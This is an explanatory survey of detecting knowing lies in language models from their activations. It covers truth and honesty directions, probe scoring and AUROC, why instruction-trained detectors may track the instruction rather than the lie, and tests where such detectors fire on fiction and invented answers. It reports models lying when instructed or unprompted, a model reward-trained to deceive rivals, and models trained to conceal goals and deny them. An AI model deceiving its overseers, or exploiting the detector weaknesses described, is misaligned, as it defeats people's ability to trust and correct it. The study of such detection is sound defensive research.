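# Telling knowing lies from honest mistakes and hallucinations in a language model's activations

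## Lies, honest mistakes and hallucinations, and how activations are read

Lie detection for language models is a line of AI safety research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a model, whether the model believes what it is writing. This is difficult because a language model (a neural network that writes text one word-piece, or token, at a time) can write the same false sentence, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", for different reasons. If it has learned that the capital is Canberra but writes Sydney because someone told it to mislead the user, it is lying. If it has learned the common misconception and would give anybody the same answer, it is making an honest mistake. If it has learned no answer, it may write Sydney because Sydney is a famous Australian city, in which case it is guessing.

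A lie, an honest mistake and a hallucination can have exactly the same wording, so telling them apart requires evidence beyond the text. One possible source is the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes and generates text. Researchers have extracted "honesty directions" from these activations and used them as lie detectors. Despite the name, it is unclear whether such a detector picks up lying, being wrong or just being unsure.

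### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, set out the vocabulary that later work on lie detection borrows. They compare what a system states, what it believes and what is true. For every statement S:

- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true;
- honest: if the system states S, then it believes S;
- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

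A system is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it believes what it states. A system that is honest and also undeluded, meaning that its beliefs are true, is truthful. A false statement must therefore come from a system that either stated something it doesn't believe or believed something false. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) sorts false outputs this way, into dishonesty and "capability failures", where the model faithfully passes on a false belief.

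A model that knows more makes fewer honest mistakes, but it doesn't necessarily lie less. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and honesty in 27 models by pressuring each model to lie about something, then asking about the same thing neutrally to get its belief. Models trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A test that only marks answers right or wrong would miss this difference, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticizes earlier honesty benchmarks for often conflating a lack of knowledge with active deception. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the remedies differ too: better training signals can reduce falsehoods that arise as a side effect of training, while falsehoods that serve a goal call for constraints on the goal.

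The two-way split doesn't cleanly fit the guessing model, though, because not believing S is different from believing that S is false. A model that guesses "Sydney" asserts something it doesn't believe, so it fails the *Truthful AI* test of honesty, but it isn't hiding a contrary belief. Ren and colleagues record "no belief" rather than a lie in such cases, where a model's neutral answers show no knowledge or contradict one another.

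### What counts as a lie

A knowing lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, whether or not it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates this with Sartre's story "The Wall", in which Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner about where his comrade is hiding. The prisoner thinks the comrade is with his cousins but says he is in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner has lied even though his statement is true.

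Crossing belief with fact, and keeping a column for speakers with no belief, gives six cases:

| | Speaker believes it true | Speaker believes it false | Speaker has no belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually true | Honest and correct: a model that knows the answer writes "Canberra" | A lie that happens to be true: a model convinced of Sydney tries to mislead and writes "Canberra" | Lucky guess: "Canberra" |
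| Actually false | Honest mistake: a model convinced of Sydney writes "Sydney" | Ordinary lie: a model that knows the answer writes "Sydney" | Invented answer: "Sydney" |

Not everyone defines lying this way. The traditional definition in philosophy adds an intention to make the listener believe the statement. Ren and colleagues keep that condition, but they build it into their scenarios and don't check for it. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, drop it, arguing that nobody has clearly defined "intention" for a language model. They define a lie as a wrong answer to a question whose right answer the model knows. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also require a false statement that the model believes to be false. Because both definitions require the statement to be false, they exclude the prisoner in the cemetery story. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin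 and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, instead start from the plain version, "it states something it believes to be false". Evans and colleagues use "lie" for a falsehood selected to benefit the speaker, whatever the speaker believes.

Lying is also narrower than deceiving. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him last night. She misleads John without lying, so a detector built strictly for lies should not flag her answer.

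### What "hallucination" covers

"Hallucination" is the most loosely used of these terms. Its core sense is a plausible but false output that a model produces without aiming at a falsehood. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They attribute such guesses to the way models are tested. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that says it doesn't know, and developers tune their models to do well on the tests.

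If a model's answers change from one attempt to the next, that suggests it had no belief behind any of them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve "confabulation" for these arbitrary errors, such as when a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. They object that people also use "hallucination" for errors a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, for systematic failures of reasoning, and even for lies told in pursuit of a reward. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that, without an agreed definition, lies can be counted as hallucinations or treated as a separate category.

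In its core sense, "hallucination" excludes lies, because a liar aims at a falsehood, but includes invented answers. A stable false association, such as one learned from inaccurate travel blogs that Sydney is Australia's capital, is both a hallucination and an honest mistake. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) found that some hallucinations occur even when the model holds the right answer. Because the word covers all these cases, the claim that a lie detector "also catches hallucinations" could mean several things.

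### From activations to a score

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, and each layer reads the list, computes something and adds the result to it. The glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this running total, the residual stream, as the central pathway for information in the model. The 70-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, or about 655,000 numbers per token in total.

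A list of 8,192 numbers is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. The hypothesis behind honesty directions is that a point's position along some arrow shows how honest the model is being. A two-dimensional example is enough to show how to find such an arrow.

In a simplified example, a model gives three honest answers, with activations (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), and tells three lies, with activations (4, 3), (5, 2) and (6, 4). The honest answers average (2, 2) and the lies average (5, 3). Subtracting the honest average from the lie average gives (3, 1), the difference-of-means direction, which points from honesty towards lying. A new answer's score is the dot product of its activation with this direction, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A higher score means the answer's activation is more like those of the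 lies. An answer at (5, 1) scores 3×5 + 1×1 = 16, and an answer at (1, 1) scores 4.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use the same recipe to find a truth direction, with true and false statements in place of honest and dishonest answers:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation over true statements, such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and μ⁻ is the average over false ones. The score of a new activation x is the dot product θ·x, which a logistic function can convert into a number between 0 and 1. The method also requires choosing which layer and token to read. Marks and Tegmark read layer 15 of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, at the full stop that ends the sentence, because their experiments suggested that the model gathers information about the whole statement there. Zou and colleagues instead find their honesty direction by taking the main axis along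 which paired honest and dishonest activations differ. This direction points towards honesty, so they flip the sign of the score to detect lies.

All of these are linear probes, small classifiers that multiply each activation by a weight, add up the products and compare the total with a cut-off. Logistic regression, another common way to choose the weights, adjusts them until the predicted labels fit the examples as well as possible. Marks and Tegmark found it about as accurate as difference-of-means, but pushing activations along the difference-of-means directions had more effect on the model's output. That is some reason to prefer those directions, since a probe by itself shows only a correlation. The model may compute a quantity that predicts lying without using it to lie.

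### Thresholds and AUROC

The detector labels an answer a lie if its score is above a chosen threshold. Suppose three new lies from the toy model score 16, 14 and 10, and three new honest answers score 4, 8 and 11. With the threshold at 13, halfway between the scores of the two training averages, the detector catches two of the lies and raises no false alarms. With the threshold at 9, it catches all three lies but also flags the honest answer that scored 11, a false-positive rate of one in three. Researchers often set the threshold using honest answers alone. *Telling FIBS* (2026) sets it so that 2% of a model's honest answers would be flagged as lies.

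AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. The toy example has nine such pairs, and the lie scores higher in all but one, where the lie scores 10 and the honest answer scores 11. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score honest answers above lies.

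A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most of the cases it is meant to catch when its false-positive rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsified claims reaches an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, it catches 56.8% of the runs with falsification. At a threshold that flags 1%, it catches 18.9%. Even a 2% rate means 200 false alarms in every 10,000 honest answers, so low false-positive rates are the ones that matter in practice. Small errors in setting the threshold also matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their deception probe caught at least 96% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2% after they corrected it.

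### Which cells set off the detector?

This arithmetic doesn't show what a direction measures. In the toy model, the first number might rise when the model is unsure what to write next, and the second when the sentence contradicts its belief. The training lies raised both, which is plausible because Australia has only one capital but many other cities a lying model could name. The direction (3, 1) has a perfect AUROC on the six training examples, but it gives uncertainty three times the weight of contradiction. A model that is merely guessing, at (5, 2), scores 17, so the detector wrongly flags it as lying. A model telling one well-rehearsed lie, at (2, 3), scores 9, so the detector misses it. A model that sincerely believes the capital is Sydney probably scores the same as it would on a true answer, because its activations can't carry a fact about Australia that it doesn't have.

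The same problem occurs in real data. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model assigned to the sentence. With "not" inserted into the same statements, the correlation was −0.63. A probe built from the plain statements alone could be detecting probability rather than truth, so Marks and Tegmark also tested their probes on negated statements.

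To find out what an honesty direction detects, we can check which cells of the table it fires on. A lie detector would fire on every cell in the "believes it false" column, including the lie that happens to be true, and on no others. A falsehood detector would fire along the bottom row, and an uncertainty detector would fire on the guesses, whether or not they are correct. Zou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their detector picked out both deliberate falsehoods and hallucinations, so perhaps it was detecting something other than lying. Sorting real outputs into the cells requires establishing what a model believes, which is hard.

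If an auditor asks a model whether it has a hidden goal and the detector flags its answer of "no", she needs to know whether the model lied or didn't know the answer. Cooney and colleagues point out that a single dangerous act can be hard to tell from a mistake that is unlikely to recur, and that evidence the model also had a bad goal is a stronger reason to expect more harm.

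## What a contrastive honesty direction is trained to separate

A direction found by comparing two sets of activations can pick up anything that differs between the sets. Researchers find a truth direction by comparing activations from true and false statements, and a contrastive honesty direction by comparing activations from the same model when it is told to be honest and when it is told to be dishonest. They can find either direction even if the model never lies.

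### The truth direction

Marks and Tegmark compute their difference-of-means direction θ from true and false statements about facts that the model has almost certainly learned. They filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and centred the activations by subtracting their overall average. They chose to read activations at the closing full stop because of an experiment in which the model classified the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. They swapped in activations from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, one position at a time, and swaps at the end of the statement were among those that pushed the model's output towards "true".

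When the new statements come from the same source as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark also correct for other ways in which statements vary:

p(x) = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

Here σ is the logistic function, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class's average. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions along which statements differ a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. This correction is left out for statements from other datasets.

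A direction found from plain statements alone often fails on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with a second direction. They approximate a statement's activation as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues choose the two directions that make the formula fit the recorded activations best, by least squares.

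Suppose t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 2) and μ is zero. True plain statements are at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so the difference of means for plain statements is (2, 4). A true negated statement, such as "Sydney is not the capital of Australia", is at (1, −2), and its dot product with that direction is 2 − 8 = −6. A false negated statement is at (−1, 2) and scores +6, so the direction ranks false negated statements above true ones. If the training set has equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the t_P parts cancel in the averages. The difference of means becomes (2, 0), which ranks both kinds correctly.

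Bürger and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. On topics they had left out of training, t_G classified plain and negated statements accurately, while t_P misclassified nearly all the negated ones. Their full detector, which uses both directions, correctly classified 94% of simple statements and 95% of more complex cases in which the model itself produced the falsehood.

Later work found that truth directions are less universal than that suggests. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, report that the directions depend heavily on the layer and emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks. A simple instruction to evaluate correctness also changed the directions and how well they generalized. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*,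 found good transfer to short conversations that end with a false statement, but poor transfer when more conversation follows it. Adding a closing phrase that asked the model to look for truths and lies improved transfer a lot. A closing phrase about counting letters helped less, but it still helped, so part of the problem was that the conversations ended differently. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens wrote the conversations in advance and use "lie" to mean any falsehood.

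Marks and Tegmark train their truth directions only on uncontroversial facts, so they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "believed by this model". Better training data of the same kind won't remove this limit. They also explicitly leave deception out of scope. If someone tells a model to answer incorrectly and it writes that Paris is in Egypt, they count that as following an instruction, which their datasets don't cover.

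### The honesty direction

Zou and colleagues vary the instruction and keep the statement fixed. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Take a set of true statements.
2. Present each statement as the model's own reply to the instruction "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world". Do the same with "a dishonest person".
3. Cut the reply off after each token in turn, and record the activation at the last remaining token. Call the activations A⁺ under the honest instruction and A⁻ under the dishonest one.
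4. Subtract each matching pair, reversing the sign of every other difference, and scale the differences to a standard size: dᵢ = (−1)ⁱ(Aᵢ⁺ − Aᵢ⁻).
5. Find the axis along which these differences vary most, their first principal component v. Use the labels to decide which end of v means "honest".
6. Score any new activation x as x·v.

The signs alternate in step 4 because principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average. If every difference pointed from dishonest to honest, that subtraction would remove the direction the researchers are looking for. To detect lies, Zou and colleagues sum the reversed score over the middle 20 layers, which gives one number per token.

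The direction v was over 90% accurate at identifying which of the two instructions a held-out example had. The sentences are true under both instructions, so the test contains no lies, and the accuracy measures how well v identifies the instruction, not how well it detects lies.

Zou and colleagues also tried their detector on scenarios with no instruction to lie. In one, a student has thrown out a teacher's gradebook to hide a D−, and the teacher asks the class to report their grades honestly. The detector reacted more strongly when the model, under extra pressure, decided to claim a B+. It also reacted to the words "too high that it would raise suspicion", where the model was discussing the consequences of a lie. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector picks up activity associated with lying as well as lies themselves. It could equally be reacting to the subject of deception,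 and a few illustrated examples aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### The identification argument

The difficulty is more general than any one experiment. Stated in steps, the argument is:

1. A fitting method has only activations and labels to work with. The name that researchers give the label has no effect on the result.
2. If two properties match on every training example, labelling the examples by either one gives the same labels, and therefore the same direction.
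3. In the training sets for honesty directions, several properties do match. For example, if a model writes its own answers and always obeys, then every answer under the dishonest instruction is false, the model disbelieves it, and the prompt asked for a lie.
4. Held-out examples from the same recipe have the same matching properties, so high accuracy on them can't show which property the direction follows.
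5. In the cases that matter for safety, the properties come apart. A model might lie when nobody has asked it to.

So neither the training method nor its held-out accuracy establishes that a direction detects lying, although it may do so. An instruction to be dishonest might put a model into the same internal state as a lie it tells for its own reasons, and a direction found from instructions would then work on both. People who use the method hope this is true, but only tests on other kinds of cases can show whether it is.

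Which properties match depends on the recipe. This table shows what differs between the two sets of activations in each:

| Property | True against false statements | True sentences supplied under honest and dishonest instructions | Model's own answers under the two instructions, if it always obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | differs | same | differs |
| The model disbelieves it | differs | same | differs |
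| The prompt asks for a lie | same | differs | differs |
| The reply disobeys the prompt | same | differs | same |

The middle column shows the method of Zou and colleagues. They supply only true sentences, so falsity and disbelief don't vary. Disobedience varies because a true sentence goes against the instruction when the speaker is supposed to be dishonest.

A small linear model shows what follows. Suppose each activation has three numbers: a disbelief number, which is 1 when the model disbelieves what it is writing; an instruction number, which is 3 when the prompt asks for a lie; and a disobedience number, which is 1 when the reply goes against the prompt. All are otherwise 0, except that talk of deception raises the instruction number to 1. Taking the difference of means for each recipe, and pointing it towards lying, gives:

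- true against false statements: (1, 0, 0)
- supplied true sentences: (0, 3, 1)
- the model's own answers: (1, 3, 0)

Each direction separates its own training examples perfectly. On new cases they give these scores:

| New case | Activation | True against false | Supplied true sentences | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lie | (1, 3, 0) | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Unprompted lie | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
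| Ordinary honest answer | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest answer about how scams work | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| True answer despite an instruction to lie | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | 10 | 9 |

On both honesty directions, the honest answer about scams scores higher than the unprompted lie. On the direction from supplied sentences, the model that refused to lie scores highest. The truth direction does well only because disbelief has a separate number in this example. In real activations, disbelief is mixed with other things, such as polarity, and the truth direction would also flag a novel.

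### What each possibility predicts

Belief and conflict are easy to confuse, and a direction might track either. A direction that tracks belief is active whenever the model represents a sentence as false, while one that tracks conflict is active only if the model also puts the sentence forward as true. A model writing a story about a dragon in Sydney represents the sentence about the dragon as false but isn't claiming that the dragon exists, so only the belief direction would be active.

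In the table below, every sentence is false:

| What the direction tracks | Instructed lie | Unprompted lie | Sincere misconception | Invented answer | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World truth: the sentence is false | fires | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| Belief: the model disbelieves the sentence | fires | fires | silent | unclear | fires |
| Instruction: the prompt asks for a lie | fires | silent | silent | silent | silent, unless a request for fiction looks like a request to lie |
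| Inventing rather than recalling | fires if the model has to make something up | fires if the model has to make something up | silent | fires | fires |
| Conflict between belief and assertion | fires | fires | silent | silent | silent |

Strictly speaking, a direction is a lie detector only if it tracks conflict between what the model believes and what it asserts. Instructed lies are the easiest cases to produce but the least informative, because nearly every candidate direction activates on them. Unprompted lies are much better for ruling out that a direction tracks the instruction to lie, and fiction is much better for distinguishing directions that track belief from those that track conflict.

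No direction can fully match the world-truth row, because activations can't encode facts the model never learned. If a detector flags sincere misconceptions, the model most likely had some doubt about them.

Belief and invention are the hardest pair to separate. If lying usually means making something up, they differ only on hallucinations, where the model has no belief and the belief row contains no firm prediction. A detector that fires on hallucinations is therefore difficult to interpret. In role-play, it is also unclear whether the model's belief or its character's counts, and von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on this question.

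### How often the labels agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tests the identification argument with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to give allies the true bit and rivals the opposite one. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted on those conversations could be following either. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". With rivals the two are opposites, so a probe whose AUROC is *a* for the true bit must have an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the answer the game calls for.

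Jayabahu had used reward to train one of the models, a version of Gemma-2-9B, to lie to rivals every time. A probe fitted only on its conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when tested on rivals, which is almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still readable. The first probe's low score is therefore not evidence that training taught the model to hide the truth from probes.

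That second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it needed labelled lies, which an auditor may not have. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it rather than anything like a belief. Still, the experiment shows that a backwards score doesn't mean the information is gone. Aliasing also doesn't always make a probe score backwards. In two models that had learned to give every rival the same answer, the probes fitted on allies still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

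Another of Jayabahu's comparisons shows that probes with the same held-out accuracy can perform very differently on other conversations. Two probes for the same Llama model, fitted under different wordings of the instructions, both had perfect accuracy on held-out conversations with allies. On the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

For honesty directions, the labels to compare are "the prompt asks for a lie" and "the answer is a lie". Jayabahu derives how often they agree, counting only cases where the dishonest instruction really does call for a false answer:

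agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest is the share of answers that are lies under the honest instruction, and d_deceptive is the share under the dishonest one. The labels agree when the model is told to be honest and doesn't lie, or is told to be dishonest and does. The formula averages the agreement rates for the two instructions, so it assumes equal numbers of examples under each. It also assumes that every answer is either true or false.

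In one of Jayabahu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% of the time under the dishonest one. In 1,000 trials of each, the label for the instruction would agree with the label for whether the model lied 882 times under the honest instruction and 688 times under the dishonest one, or in 78.5% of all 2,000 trials. The other 430 trials are the useful ones for telling whether a probe detects the instruction or the lie.

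A more obedient model produces fewer trials on which the labels disagree. Gemma-2-9B never lied under the standard honest instruction and always lied under the dishonest one, so the labels agreed on 100% of trials and no amount of data from that set-up could separate them. When the dishonest instruction was only a hint, Gemma lied 3.8% of the time, and agreement fell to 51.9%. Getting 25 trials on which the labels disagree takes about 100 trials at 75% agreement and 2,500 at 99%. Researchers can calculate how many trials they need before training a probe, since the number depends only on how often the model lies.

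Jayabahu also ran a control in which no lying was possible. He inserted replies that didn't state any value for the bit and trained probes to tell the honest instruction from the dishonest one. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.989 to 1.000. With both the game episodes and the instruction wordings held out, the range was 0.66 to 0.95, although those probes also had fewer training examples. A probe can therefore succeed at the training task for an honesty direction even when none of the replies are lies.

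This also bears on published detectors. Jayabahu notes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their deception probe on inserted true facts, much as Zou and colleagues did. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe partly depends on whether a scenario is related to deception. In their 2026 paper *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues attribute 70.6% of the variation in AUROC among some 2,000 probes to the pair of instructions used for fitting. If all those pairs had picked out one underlying honesty signal, the wording should have mattered much less. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused any particular detector to fail, and his own evidence comes mainly from a single game with one-token answers.

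### Prompted and unprompted lies

If an honesty detector mostly responds to whether the model was instructed to lie, it should do well on requested lies and badly on others. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gap on DolusChat, a dataset of scenarios in which an AI assistant holds sensitive information and a user asks about something related to it. The detector is a logistic regression on middle-layer activations at the last token of the response.

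To get lies in the models' own words, they usually added an instruction to deceive, but the models sometimes deceived without one. These unprompted cases made up 271 of the 2,979 deceptive responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 122 of the 2,928 from a 70-billion-parameter one. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared each deceptive response with a truthful response to the same scenario, and measured how often the deceptive one scored higher:

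| Model and detector's training data | Unprompted deception |
|---|---|
| 8B, the model's own responses | 0.61 |
| 8B, ready-made responses | 0.54 |
| 70B, the model's own responses | 0.72 |
| 70B, ready-made responses | 0.53 |

The figures for prompted deception were between 0.90 and 1.00. At the threshold for actual use, the detector flagged 9% of the 8B model's unprompted cases and 2% of the 70B model's.

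The overall AUROCs, 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger, did not reveal this. Unprompted cases were about 4% of the larger model's deceptive responses. If a detector ranked the other 96% perfectly and ranked these at chance, its overall AUROC would be 0.96×1 + 0.04×0.5 = 0.98.

This doesn't prove that the detector follows the instruction, partly because the unprompted lies are subtle. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't treat the result as strong evidence of a broken detector for the same reason. The responses mislead by omission, euphemism, selective framing or made-up detail. In one scenario, a refugee shelter has received only 60% of its promised supplies. The "deceptive" response claims that the programme is meeting 82% of its commitments, but then admits that the last shipment was 40% short. Misleading by omission isn't lying, and made-up detail may be a hallucination, so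 the detector may be right not to flag some of these responses.

The other problem is that the detectors trained on ready-made responses did no better. DolusChat pairs a truthful and a deceptive response to the same prompt, so those detectors couldn't have learned from a difference in instructions. They may have learned to recognize blatant lies, and prompted lies are probably more blatant than unprompted ones. The result shows that success on prompted lies doesn't carry over to unprompted deception, but not how much of the gap comes from the instruction.

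*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trains probes on each kind of lie and tests them on the other. Probes trained on unprompted deception transferred to instructed deception with close to the highest possible accuracy. Probes trained on instructed deception did worse on unprompted deception than probes trained on unprompted deception. The linear model above gives the same asymmetry. Training on unprompted lies gives the direction (1, 0, 0), which also works on instructed lies, whereas training on instructed lies gives (1, 3, 0), which mostly reflects the instruction. Consistent with this, probes trained on unprompted deception performed poorly at the last token of the prompt, before the response began. An instruction to lie is already in the prompt by then, but an unprompted lie may not take shape until the model starts writing.

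Probes can still detect unprompted lies. *Telling FIBS* tests probes on seven models that their developers deliberately trained to have something to hide, and that deny it when asked. The best probe from Cooney and colleagues, who chose its layer and type by how well it did on prompted lies, had a median AUROC of 0.75 on these models. A new probe had a median of 0.94. The older probe reads one layer at one token, while the new one reads six layers and every token of the user's last message and the model's reply. Simpler probes from the same project, limited to one layer and one token, had medians between 0.74 and 0.86 at the deeper layers. So the older probe was weak on unprompted lies at least partly because it read so little of the model's activity.

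## Whether honesty directions react to invented answers

The idea that an honesty direction also detects hallucinations goes back to a single sentence from 2023, in which Zou and colleagues wrote that their lie detector could identify deliberate falsehoods, hallucinations and misleading statements. Their evidence was a handful of example conversations. They reported no rates for any of these categories and left a full evaluation to later work.

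They also compared two scans of a 33-billion-parameter Vicuna model. In one, the model says it would admit to copying a friend's homework. In the other, it says it would tell the police that a killing was self-defence. The second reply produced much more "dishonest" activity, but it was also about homicide, so the comparison doesn't isolate lying.

Another observation by Zou and colleagues suggests how a lie detector might come to flag guesses. In the story about the stolen gradebook, the model admits to a D−. At the grade token, it gave D a probability of 39.8%, C 37.3%, and A and B about 11% each. They interpret this spread as a potential for dishonesty, which is reasonable because the prompt states the real grade. But a model that is making up an answer may also spread its probability over several candidates, and if the detector's score rises with that spread, it will also rise for invented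 answers.

### Testing the detector when nobody is lying

In 2024 a researcher built an honesty detector for Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The detector used the method of Zou and colleagues, except that a small classifier learned how much weight to give each layer. It scored each token from 0 (dishonest) to 1 (honest). The researcher tested it on much more than lies, using prompts written by GPT-4.

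The detector worked well on requested lies, such as replies to "Tell me a lie about the Eiffel Tower". About three-quarters of the time, tokens in lies scored below 0.1 and tokens in facts scored above 0.8. In one exception, the model was told to fabricate something about Shakespeare's works but wrote that he is widely regarded as one of the greatest writers in English, and the detector scored this as honest. If the detector had responded only to the instruction, it would have flagged the reply, so it was responding at least partly to what the model wrote.

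The researcher tested hallucinations with 143 pairs of questions. Each pair had a factual question, such as what goes into a Caesar salad, and a similar question with no answer, such as what goes into a "Grinmoss Potion". Mistral-7B made up ingredients for the potion, and the detector scored them as a lie. Across all the pairs, the average score per reply separated invented answers from real ones well. This is much better evidence than the 2023 examples because nobody had told the model to lie.

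A Grinmoss Potion sounds like something from a fantasy novel, though, so the model may have taken the question as a request for fiction. The researcher looked separately at less fanciful questions, such as those beginning "Who wrote" or "Who painted". The detector still scored the invented answers as less honest, but the gap was smaller.

The detector also fired on replies that weren't lies or hallucinations:

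- **Fiction.** A story about a robot discovering emotions scored as far more dishonest than a history of the Silk Road, and the same held across 20 prompts of each type.
- **Correct code.** The detector fired when the model wrote a program to print "do as i say" ten times. It fired much less when the phrase was "hello world".
- **Correct arithmetic.** Working out how many of 10 dollars are left after spending 3 caused little reaction, but changing the dollars to imaginary "qubiots" set the detector off.
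- **The word "No".** When the researcher forced the model to answer "Do you like dogs?" with "Yes" and then with "No", the detector fired only on "No".

It mostly stayed silent when the model gave opinions.

### Does it detect anything other than recall?

The researcher suggested that the detector fires whenever the model is doing something other than retrieving a fact. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the audit's result the same way. This would explain why the detector scores inventions and fiction like lies, and why it scores an unusual program as more lie-like than one common in programming tutorials. It also fits the training data, which consisted of statements of fact and so didn't determine how the detector should score a story or a program.

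The opinions are harder to explain, since a favourite colour isn't a fact to retrieve. The researcher suggests that the model may be repeating the most common opinions online, which is close to retrieval. That could be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because almost any fluent text could then count as retrieval. The detector also fired on "I don't have personal preferences", a stock chatbot sentence. A separate sensitivity to negation explains this better and would also explain the result for "No", so the direction probably mixes at least two properties.

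Another possible explanation is that the detector reacts to uncertainty about the next token, since "qubiots" is less predictable than "dollars". One example from the model Wizard-Vicuna 7B is evidence against this. The detector fired on the second half of a correct statement of the speed of light, even though the model assigned very high probabilities to the tokens it generated.

The results for other models are a bigger problem for the retrieval hypothesis:

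| Type of reply | Mistral-7B | Phi-3 | Wizard-Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested lies | fires | fires, once the model stops refusing | fires |
| Invented answers | fires | silent | no clear difference from real answers |
| Fiction | fires | mostly silent | fires, but less strongly |
| Code and reasoning | fires | mostly silent | fires |

Phi-3 tended to refuse both the lies and the unanswerable questions, so the researcher started its replies with phrases such as "Sure! Here you go:" and removed the remaining refusals. The detector still didn't separate Phi-3's inventions from its factual answers. Wizard-Vicuna's detector fired on code but didn't separate them either. If it were detecting a lack of retrieval, it should have fired on the inventions too.

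The same method produced a detector that reacts to invented answers in one of three models. I wouldn't put much weight on that ratio, because the models are small and the tests are mostly visual comparisons, but it does show that not all honesty directions react to invented answers. Even a perfect retrieval detector would miss some hallucinations, because a model can recall a false association in much the same way as a fact.

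### Adding fiction to the training data

The researcher then tried to stop the Mistral-7B detector from flagging fiction. The original training data paired facts with lies. The new data paired each lie once with a fact and once with the opening of a story, and both the fact and the story counted as honest.

This failed with principal component analysis, the method of Zou and colleagues, and with difference-of-means, but it worked with logistic regression. An example shows why the method might matter. Suppose each activation has a dishonesty number and a style number, with lies at (1, 0), facts at (0, 0) and stories at (0, 10). The honest examples, which are the facts and stories, average (0, 5), so the difference of means is (1, −5), which mostly measures style. If the style number varies by just 1 between ordinary sentences, the score moves by 5, while a lie and a fact differ by only 1.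 Logistic regression can give style no weight and use the direction (1, 0), which separates lies from both facts and stories.

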